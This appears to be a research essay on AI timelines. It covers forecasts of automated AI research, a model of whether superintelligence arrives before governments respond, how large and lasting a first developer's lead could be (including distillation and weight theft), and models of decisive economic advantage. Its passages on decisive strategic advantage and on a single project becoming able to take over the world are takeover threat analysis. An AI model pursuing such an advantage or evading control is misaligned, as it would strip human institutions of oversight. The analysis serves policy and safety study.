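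Kokotajlo put the probability at over 50% and Erdil at about 20%, for the same milestone over the same period. They disagree mainly about whether software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Erdil takes that to mean efficiency improving by many orders of magnitude, until a company made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

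Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, but he expects automated researchers to fix such weaknesses fairly quickly. Whether they would is the same uncertainty as the value of r after full automation, which nobody has measured.

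Erdil's forecasts for full automation, a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040, fit together well. A constant yearly chance that added up to 50% by 2040 would give about 14% over the first three years. Both men accepted that their forecasts were not hugely different, and that even Erdil's odds warrant a serious plan.

Agreement among the short-timeline forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share a source, METR's report. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest influence on their new dates, and Patel cites it early in his argument. If METR mistook a one-time gain for a lasting acceleration, that mistake would make several of these forecasts too early.

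### The forecasters' records

The AI Futures Project has published unusually full records of how its forecasts have changed. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave TED-AI, or something close to it, an even chance of having arrived. The figures come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the last row, which is derived from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

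| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (in December) | 2050 (in July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. The group later pushed back its prediction, but by less than several newspapers implied, because they compared 2027 with medians given after publication.

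The group has also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. If METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario by November. Both findings can be true because the earlier grades averaged many measures, including company valuations and test scores.

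*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts a milestone before superintelligence, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest forecasting method starts from the speedup that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2, which is 1 more than no speedup. He assumed that this excess doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

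Small changes in the inputs change the forecast date considerably. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction, the date becomes November 2027. With the original doubling time and a present speedup of only 1.2, it becomes May 2029. The forecasters' own ranges were even wider. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

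Even so, the next three months surprised the group. Their full computer model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues infer a speedup of 1.7 from METR's report. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to make the second explanation plausible. The group looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

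To produce new dates, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for an SAR in those is February 2027. This is an unreliable way to use a model that has just failed, because it discards nearly all of the simulations and relies on a few unusual ones. When they also required that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

Their simpler methods are more persuasive because they don't depend on the discredited part of the model, though they rely heavily on one company's data. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gives July or September 2027, without assuming any further acceleration. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

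Forecasters who predict later dates have also made large errors, mostly by expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

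Mathematics provides the most striking example. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have underestimated progress, over a much shorter period. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached three hours and six minutes.

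This is a good reason to give the medians of 2047 and 2050 less weight, though not to ignore them. Most of Todd's examples are test scores and revenue, and AI can beat a forecast on a mathematics test by years without being able to run a hospital. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on tests could still be right about its progress on tasks that nobody knows how to measure.

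### Comparing two waits

None of these forecasts directly gives the chance that superintelligence arrives before an adequate response. Estimating that chance requires comparing how long each would take. Suppose a clear warning has just occurred. Let *a* be the average number of years until superintelligence arrives if nobody deliberately slows it down, and *b* the average number of years until an adequate response is in force.

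The simplest assumption is that both waits are exponential, which means that each event is equally likely in every month until it happens. If the average wait is three years, the event happens at a rate of one third per year. Superintelligence therefore has a rate of 1/*a* and the response a rate of 1/*b*. If the two are independent, the chance that superintelligence comes first is its share of the combined rate:

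(1/*a*) ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*) = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

| Illustration | *a* | *b* | Calculation | Chance superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow institutions | 3 years | 5 years | 5 ÷ 8 | 62.5% |
| Slow institutions and very fast AI | 1 year | 5 years | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
| Prepared institutions | 3 years | 1 year | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |

These are illustrations, not estimates, but the values of *b* are realistic. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took just over five years to become enforceable, and California's much weaker SB 53 took about one year to come into force. Leicht and Singer (2026) judge that most institutions can't keep up with AI's capabilities, in a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment titled *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Their judgment suggests that the slower cases are more likely.

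Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are the right source for *a*. The model already accounts for the response through *b*, so a forecast that allowed for government action would count that action twice. But a forecast that assumes no slowdown is not a prediction of what will happen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the AI Futures Project had been unclear about this distinction, and that some authors had been assuming no slowdown while their published notes implied the opposite. Since August, all the group's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

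The formula *a* = −*t* ÷ ln(1 − *p*) converts a forecast's probability *p* of arrival within *t* years into an average wait, *a*. In Christiano's forecast, *t* is 1 and *p* is one third, so *a* is about 2.5 years. The table treats METR's report as the clear warning and counts from each forecast's date.

| Forecast | Implied *a* | Chance superintelligence comes first if *b* is 5 years | If *b* is 1 year |
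|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1 in 3 within a year | 2.5 years | 67% | 29% |
| Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | 3 years | 62% | 25% |
| Erdil: 20% before 2029 | 9.4 years | 35% | 10% |
| Expert panel: about 40% by 2050 | 47 years | 10% | 2% |

Kokotajlo's figure is over 50%, so his row is a minimum. The panel's row probably overstates *a*, because its members could allow for a deliberate slowdown and because of the panel's record. Based on the three forecasts given in November, the chance that superintelligence comes first is between about one third and two thirds if institutions need five years to respond, and between 10% and 29% if they need one. The chance depends about as much on how quickly institutions act as on whether Christiano's or Erdil's forecast is right.

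### What the model leaves out

Real waits are not exponential. With an average of five years, the formula gives an 18% chance that an adequate response is in force within the first year. That may be too high for a legislature that has to draft a bill, pass it and hire inspectors. If the response always took exactly five years and *a* were three, superintelligence would come first 81% of the time instead of 62.5%. The formula also allows superintelligence to arrive the day after the warning, an error that overstates the chance that it comes first.

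A more serious problem is that the two waits affect each other. A visible accident could make institutions act much faster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a frightening accident right at the start cuts *b* from five years to one. If *a* is three years, the chance that superintelligence comes first is 62.5% without the accident and 25% with it, which averages to about 44%.

Even an inadequate response can delay superintelligence and so give institutions more time. If voluntary slowdowns added eight months to an average wait of three years for superintelligence, the chance that it comes first would fall from 62.5% to about 58%. If the average wait were one year, the same delay would lower the chance from 83% to 75%.

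There may also be no clear warning. In the model, the wait for a response starts when officials accept that there is a problem, so if they never do, superintelligence comes first. With a 30% chance of no clear warning, and the usual values of three and five years, the probability that superintelligence comes first rises from 62.5% to about 74%. This case would worry anyone who relies on GDP figures for warning. The model is too pessimistic here in one way, since a government might still act on weak evidence or pass a suitable law for some other reason.

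### The closest published estimate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives before an adequate response is in force. The closest is a forecast of how much deliberate slowing, or "pacing", will delay TED-AI, which Macroscopic Ventures commissioned from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization. The panel gave a 19% chance that pacing would cause a delay of a year or more, counting both government orders and voluntary action by companies (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, December 2026).

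The 19% does not imply an 81% chance that superintelligence comes first. Some of the delays in the 19% would be voluntary, and no rule would stop a company from changing its mind. On the other hand, a government could have strong powers and use them for only six months, or not at all. And if TED-AI is decades away, institutions could be ready long before it arrives without delaying it. Still, the figure suggests that experienced forecasters doubt anyone will slow AI down much.

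The panel's reasons are useful for thinking about *b*:

- Forecasters thought that one or two companies could slow down on their own, but that coordinating all the companies near the frontier might need a government, which would be more likely to act after AI had caused a catastrophe.
- They disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. Partly for this reason, their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%.
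- They considered American states more likely than the federal government to try, but less able to cause a long delay. Federal action would need the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

They were also divided on whether the government would cause even one month's delay. Four put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%, and those in the lower group tended to expect AI to advance soonest. Fast arrival and slow response may therefore coincide. If they do, the outcome would be worse than the formula suggests for anyone who thinks *a* is small. Oscar notes that short timelines are also more frightening, which could push governments to act, but expects the lack of time to matter more.

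When Oscar combined the panel's forecast with the AI Futures Project's dates, the median date for TED-AI moved seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten, which Oscar does not believe. If pacing is less likely on short timelines, the earliest dates should move by less.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

The disagreement about *a* should narrow somewhat during 2027. The AI Futures Project's methods predict an SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028. If AI is still speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 that summer, the earliest of those predictions will have been wrong, and a one-time gain will look more likely. If the factor has reached three or four, Erdil will have much less reason to doubt that the loop is self-reinforcing. Measurements from several companies would help more than another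 one from Anthropic, because they would show whether the speedup depends on one company's circumstances.

A company could also test the main point of dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil by holding a research team's chips constant for several months, letting AI do as much of the work as possible, and measuring whether each improvement in efficiency took less time than the last. A negative result would not rule out an explosion after full automation, but repeated acceleration on fixed chips would be strong evidence for one.

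The next serious incident will provide evidence about *b*. Officials' first statements will reveal little, so it is more useful to measure how long it takes before a regulator has a binding rule and the staff to enforce it. A rehearsal could provide some of this evidence sooner, by timing how long an agency needs to find the relevant data centers and check what they are running.

Forecasters could also answer the combined question directly by estimating the chance that, before any company builds TED-AI, a government with a leading developer in its territory will have the power to halt a training run and inspectors able to enforce the halt. Asking for separate answers with and without a major AI accident would give an estimate of how much a warning shortens *b*, which is the formula's most important input and the one with the least evidence behind it.

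## How far ahead the first developer would be, and for how long

Even if superintelligence arrives before governments can respond, the company that builds it may not stay ahead for long. On broad tests in spring 2026, the leading American companies were within about three months of one another, and the best Chinese models were probably four to eleven months behind. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into one worth several years of progress, but rivals could buy, copy or steal much of what the leader had discovered.

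### The gaps in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization, finds that the best score on the public version of its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little less than a month of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, has 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has 156.2. That puts Google and Anthropic two to three months behind OpenAI. But the uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, it outscored the latest models from both rivals.

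The order changes again when models that the public couldn't use are included. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company launched it to a limited group. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates its score at about 161. The best public models in late February scored about 157, so Anthropic had nearly four months of progress that outsiders couldn't see, though the version its staff used may have differed from the one the company launched. Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, followed on June 9, fifteen weeks after the staff got access. Anthropic's lead over its rivals was probably smaller than four months, because they had unreleased models too.

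Estimates of China's lag vary partly because analysts measure it in different ways. Some measure how long ago American models could first do what Chinese models can do now, while others forecast how long Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. The table includes an estimate by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
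|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models, May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 behind public American models, July 2026, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Chinese companies matching Mythos Preview, looking forward | About 8.6 to 11 months | scaling01 |
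| Best open-weight models behind closed ones, average for 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. Even a country with no AI industry therefore need not be more than four months behind, if it has the chips. The conversion into months is rough, though. The average gap of 8 points between open and closed models would be nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress.

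The forward-looking gap is more relevant to the first developer's lead, and forecasters broadly agree with scaling01 about it. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 by March 2027, about nine months after Fable 5 came out.

A small percentage gap between AI models can represent months of work. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5% more than GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. The United States and China may therefore be further apart than some comparisons suggest. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

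The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models at writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 software flaws. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. A country could therefore be a few months behind in general but much further behind in hacking, which would matter if power depends on hacking.

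### How a few months become years of progress

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability *L* years after the leader. The leader then builds an AI that makes its research *s* times as fast, and the follower builds an equally good one *L* years later. In the meantime, the leader makes *s* × *L* years of progress at the old pace, while the follower only reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began. When the follower gets its own boost, the gap is therefore:

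gap = *s* × *L*

| Calendar lag (*L*) | Gap if research is 1.7 times as fast | Gap if research is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months of old progress | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 0.85 years | 5 years |
| 8 months | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |

METR's findings imply that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of roughly 1.7. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth about ten months of progress at the old speed, which is useful but not overwhelming. At ten times the old speed, the same lead is worth five years of progress, as much time as separates Mythos Preview from the language models of 2021, which could barely write code.

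The follower speeds up too, however. Once its research is also ten times as fast, it covers those five years in six months, so it still reaches every level six months after the leader, as it did before the intelligence explosion. The gap in capability determines what the leader could do to its rivals on a given day, but the leader has only as long as the calendar lag to act. If building a weapon or taking over a market took a year, a six-month lag would not be enough, however large the gap.

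If research keeps accelerating, a company that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in research progress. In the earlier example where *r* is 1.5, the first round of research takes twelve months and the sixth takes about two. A company six months behind would be half a round behind in the first round and more than two rounds behind when the leader finishes the sixth.

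The lag itself grows if the follower gets a smaller boost. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, and the leader's research becomes ten times as fast while the follower's becomes only five times as fast, perhaps because it has fewer chips. In six months the leader does what used to be five years of research. The follower needs a year to do the same, so its lag doubles to twelve months. Chinese companies at least intend to keep up. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

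### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala questioned the common assumption that one developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage only if AI went from ordinary to superhuman very suddenly. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would arrive like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

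He argued from military history that, since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. His example was Germany in 1939 fighting the armies of 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be equally powerful. China's present lag falls within that range, but the gaps between the leading American companies are about four months or less.

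The historical comparison is imperfect, because an army depends on the economy around it. German forces sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts that nobody then could make. An AI company with designs five years ahead of their time might likewise have to wait for factories to build them.

A common objection was that no project could invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't have to, because every project can use the ideas that others publish. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and each of four rivals has 80. The rivals have more secret ideas in total, but each can use only 1,080 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100.

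The rivals could overtake the leader by pooling their secrets, which would give them up to 1,320 ideas. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. This second reply defends his conclusion by changing the winner from the leader to the coalition, and an alliance of several countries with that power would be very different from one company with it.

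He also had to explain why the leader's secrets would not get out. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he expected them to speed up much less than research would. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Investors could also support a company for years while it sold little.

Kokotajlo later found a serious error in the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public discoveries then let everyone find ideas ten times as fast, the rival can find 300 in less than four months, and the lead shrinks to that length even though the leader has kept all its secrets.

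He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks.

The size of the lead therefore depends on whether the leader shares what makes its research faster. Suppose it starts six months ahead and builds an AI that makes research ten times as fast. If it keeps the AI to itself and the follower takes six months to build its own, the lead stays at six months. Suppose instead that it sells the AI after six weeks, which is how long Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its limited launch. If the follower gets the full benefit, the lead falls to about eight weeks. A real follower would probably get less from a rival's product than from its own system, so the lead would be somewhere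 between eight weeks and six months.

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also agreed with a reader that a project's power might come from its lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking lead in time would matter less. Christiano, whose slogan about the Industrial Revolution Kokotajlo had borrowed, thought that a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. The 2026 measurements fit Christiano's distinction, since America's lead over China is longer than any American company's lead over its closest rival.

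### How followers catch up

**Published ideas and examples.** A follower can learn from papers and open-weight models. Even without them, it knows which problems the leader has solved, so it wastes less time on approaches that fail. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model of May 2025 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o1, released five months earlier.

Researchers who change employers remember which experiments worked, even though they can't lawfully take confidential documents. If Kokotajlo is right that progress depends on a few talented people, a rival could close much of the gap by hiring one of them.

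**Copying from model outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. One paper in the review describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those examples to train an Alibaba model.

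A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data had also mattered. There is now some evidence that distillation is important. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to American companies' improved defenses against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

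Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If the leader kept its best AI for its own researchers during an intelligence explosion, followers could copy the version on sale but not the one doing the research.

Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips in data centers in other countries, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. A follower with enough computing power can rediscover a leader's method by running many experiments, even if it doesn't know how the leader found it.

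### Theft during an intelligence explosion

All these methods take months, but theft could remove a lead in a day. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe (the methods that produced the model) and perhaps the weights (the trained parameters). A thief with the weights could run the model immediately, while one with only the recipe would still have to train a model, which can take three months or more and requires a great many chips.

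The training recipe is probably easier to steal than the model's weights. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes even at one byte per parameter, and a security team might notice that much data leaving the network. The most valuable parts of a recipe could fit in a short document or in an employee's memory.

Security at the leading companies seems poor. In July 2026 the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. This doesn't prove that Hacktron could have taken a model's weights, but a national intelligence agency would have far more people, money and time. The AI Futures Project says on its AI 2027 website that it has run more than 30 role-playing exercises, which start just after an American company has built a superhuman coder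 and China has stolen the weights.

Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. In his interview with Patel, he worries that a company might see its AI becoming dangerous and want to delay using it, only for someone to steal the system or the techniques behind it. The company would then lose the time its lead had given it to be careful, and would have to choose between continuing with an AI it didn't trust and letting the thief get ahead.

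If the leader had many more chips than the thief, stealing the model's weights would make them equal only briefly. Suppose the leader's research runs at ten times the old pace, and the thief's, with a fifth of the chips, at only twice the old pace. Six months after the theft, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace and the thief one, so the leader is four years ahead again. The thief would need two years to make up those four years through its own research. It could also steal the next model or try to sabotage the leader's data centers.

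### What could make a lead last

Secrecy protects a lead best when the company also keeps its strongest AI off the market. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" early in the acceleration, and Anthropic's redaction of evidence from METR's report is a sign of this. But a company that stops selling its best model gives up revenue it could have spent on chips, and one that sells shares has to tell investors about important developments, as Anthropic did in its filing.

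Governments can also widen the gap between the models companies have and the ones they sell. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models in mid-2026 because the rules for releasing them were uncertain. Holding models back makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. It also prevents followers from copying the unreleased models, while the leader can still use them for research.

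Chip controls work more directly. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centers. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses that access entirely. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's score on the Epoch index was rising by about 14 points a year, roughly as fast as the frontier's. If releases took twice as long but each brought the same gain, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year.

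The effect could be smaller. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. The chip shortage may therefore be pushing Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the resulting lag at up to nine months, only slightly more than the eight months CAISI measured in May.

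Scarce computing power would matter much more once AI did most of the research, because chips would then limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. A company with five times as many chips could run five times as many copies of the same AI. It could keep that advantage even after its ideas leaked, as long as rivals couldn't buy or build enough chips. But export controls on chips don't protect an American company from its American competitors, which are the closest behind it.

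## When an early lead compounds into economic dominance

If very capable AI makes its owner richer, the owner could spend the extra income on chips and data centers that prolong its lead. A rival might then fall further behind every year, even while copying many of the leader's ideas.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines such an advantage as an economic lead that feeds itself and widens faster than rivals can close it. Short of a large outside shock, nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time. The definition depends on the direction of the gap, not its size, so a country 30% richer than its rival has a decisive economic advantage if the gap is feeding itself, while a country ten times richer doesn't if the gap is closing. Having this advantage doesn't necessarily let a country force others to obey, as a decisive strategic advantage would.

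### A leader, a follower and four gaps

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models two economies that start level apart from a temporary head start for the leader. Each could be a country or a bloc of allies. AI can do any work that people can, so an economy can grow its labor force by running more AI. Four gaps separate the leader from the follower:

- *x*, technology: how much each unit of work produces
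- *z*, deployment: how much AI labor the economy actually uses
- *h*, hardware: the chips, data centers and power available to run AI
- *k*, capital: all other equipment and buildings, per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

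The gap in income per person, *y*, combines three of them:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

The other equations describe how the gaps change over time:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

| Symbol | Meaning | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
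| λ₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Work done by one AI worker, compared with a person | 1 to 16 |
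| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

If an economy deploys *a* AI workers per person, and each supplies η times as much labor as a person, its total labor is 1 + η*a* times what its people alone could supply. The variable *z* compares this multiple between the two economies.

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close as the follower copies, buys or builds what the leader has. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The model uses the term min(z, h) because an economy can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run.

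If investors respond quickly, capital grows in step with productivity, and the income gap becomes x + z (or x + h when hardware is scarce). If they respond slowly, capital catches up at the rate dk/dt = δ(y − k). Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but can't prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

### Two loops that don't need an intelligence explosion

Suppose λ₁ is negative, so there is no intelligence explosion. With plenty of hardware, the gap still grows if:

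βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side measures a loop in which using AI improves it and better AI gets used more. The right side measures how quickly the follower catches up. When hardware is short and capital adjusts quickly, the condition is:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

In this loop, the leader spends its income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, improves its technology through experience with that AI, and earns more income from the better technology. A shortage of chips slows the leader down, but it can also protect the leader from a follower who can't afford as many.

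Sytsma's "development flywheel" case has strong learning and fast catch-up, while the "scaling wall" case has weak learning and slightly faster catch-up.

| | Development flywheel | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ | −0.2 each | −0.25 each |
| β | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| ρ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| μ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning from deployment: βρ against λ₁λ₂ | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.005 < 0.0625 |
| Reinvestment in hardware: βμ against λ₁(λ₃ + μ) | 0.09 > 0.02 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |
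| Yearly growth of the gap, ample hardware | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Yearly growth of the gap, hardware short | 0.15 | −0.22 |

The feedback between the technology and deployment gaps is easiest to see once the head start is over and the two gaps are equal. Each gap then shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year as the follower catches up and grows at a rate of 0.9 because of the other gap. The net growth rate is 0.7, compounded continuously, so the gaps double in about a year. Because the gaps are logarithmic, each doubling squares the lead, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after one year, sixteenfold after two and 256-fold after three.

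That can't last, because the leader soon runs out of data centers. The technology gap then depends on hardware, which grows only as fast as income allows:

dx/dt = −0.2x + 0.9h

dh/dt = 0.1(x + h) − 0.2h = 0.1x − 0.1h

The gap *h* settles at about 0.39 times the gap *x*. Substituting that into the first equation gives a growth rate of −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.39, or about 0.15 a year, so both gaps double about every four and a half years. At that pace, a twofold income lead becomes fourfold after four and a half years and passes 100-fold after a little over twelve.

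At the scaling wall, the gap halves every three to four years instead. A twofold lead falls to 1.4-fold and then to 1.2-fold.

In Sytsma's model, an early lead compounds into dominance only if learning from experience is very strong. With the learning parameter β at 0.9, an economy that used twice as much AI labor as its rival would gain an 87% lead in productivity in a year from experience alone, before any catching up by the rival. Even at 0.5, the middle of Sytsma's range, it would gain 41%. Sytsma acknowledges that the values of β and ρ have no empirical precedent.

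Who learns from AI use also matters. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and people in India only 0.27 times as much, a 17-fold difference in use per person. But Anthropic, in California, gains much of the knowledge from Claude's use about how to build better models. Singapore gains mostly by learning to work with the model.

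### What 4,000 simulations found

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He marked the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To open a gap that large, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then put 10% of its income into hardware, one year's spending would equal ten years of the follower's output.

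| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In about 20% of runs, the two economies were converging. A longer head start made the gap larger but rarely changed whether it was growing or shrinking, so this share hardly varied. The remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, counted as decisive economic advantages, though the gap did not reach 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer. A gap can therefore be decisive by Sytsma's definition and still make little practical difference for decades.

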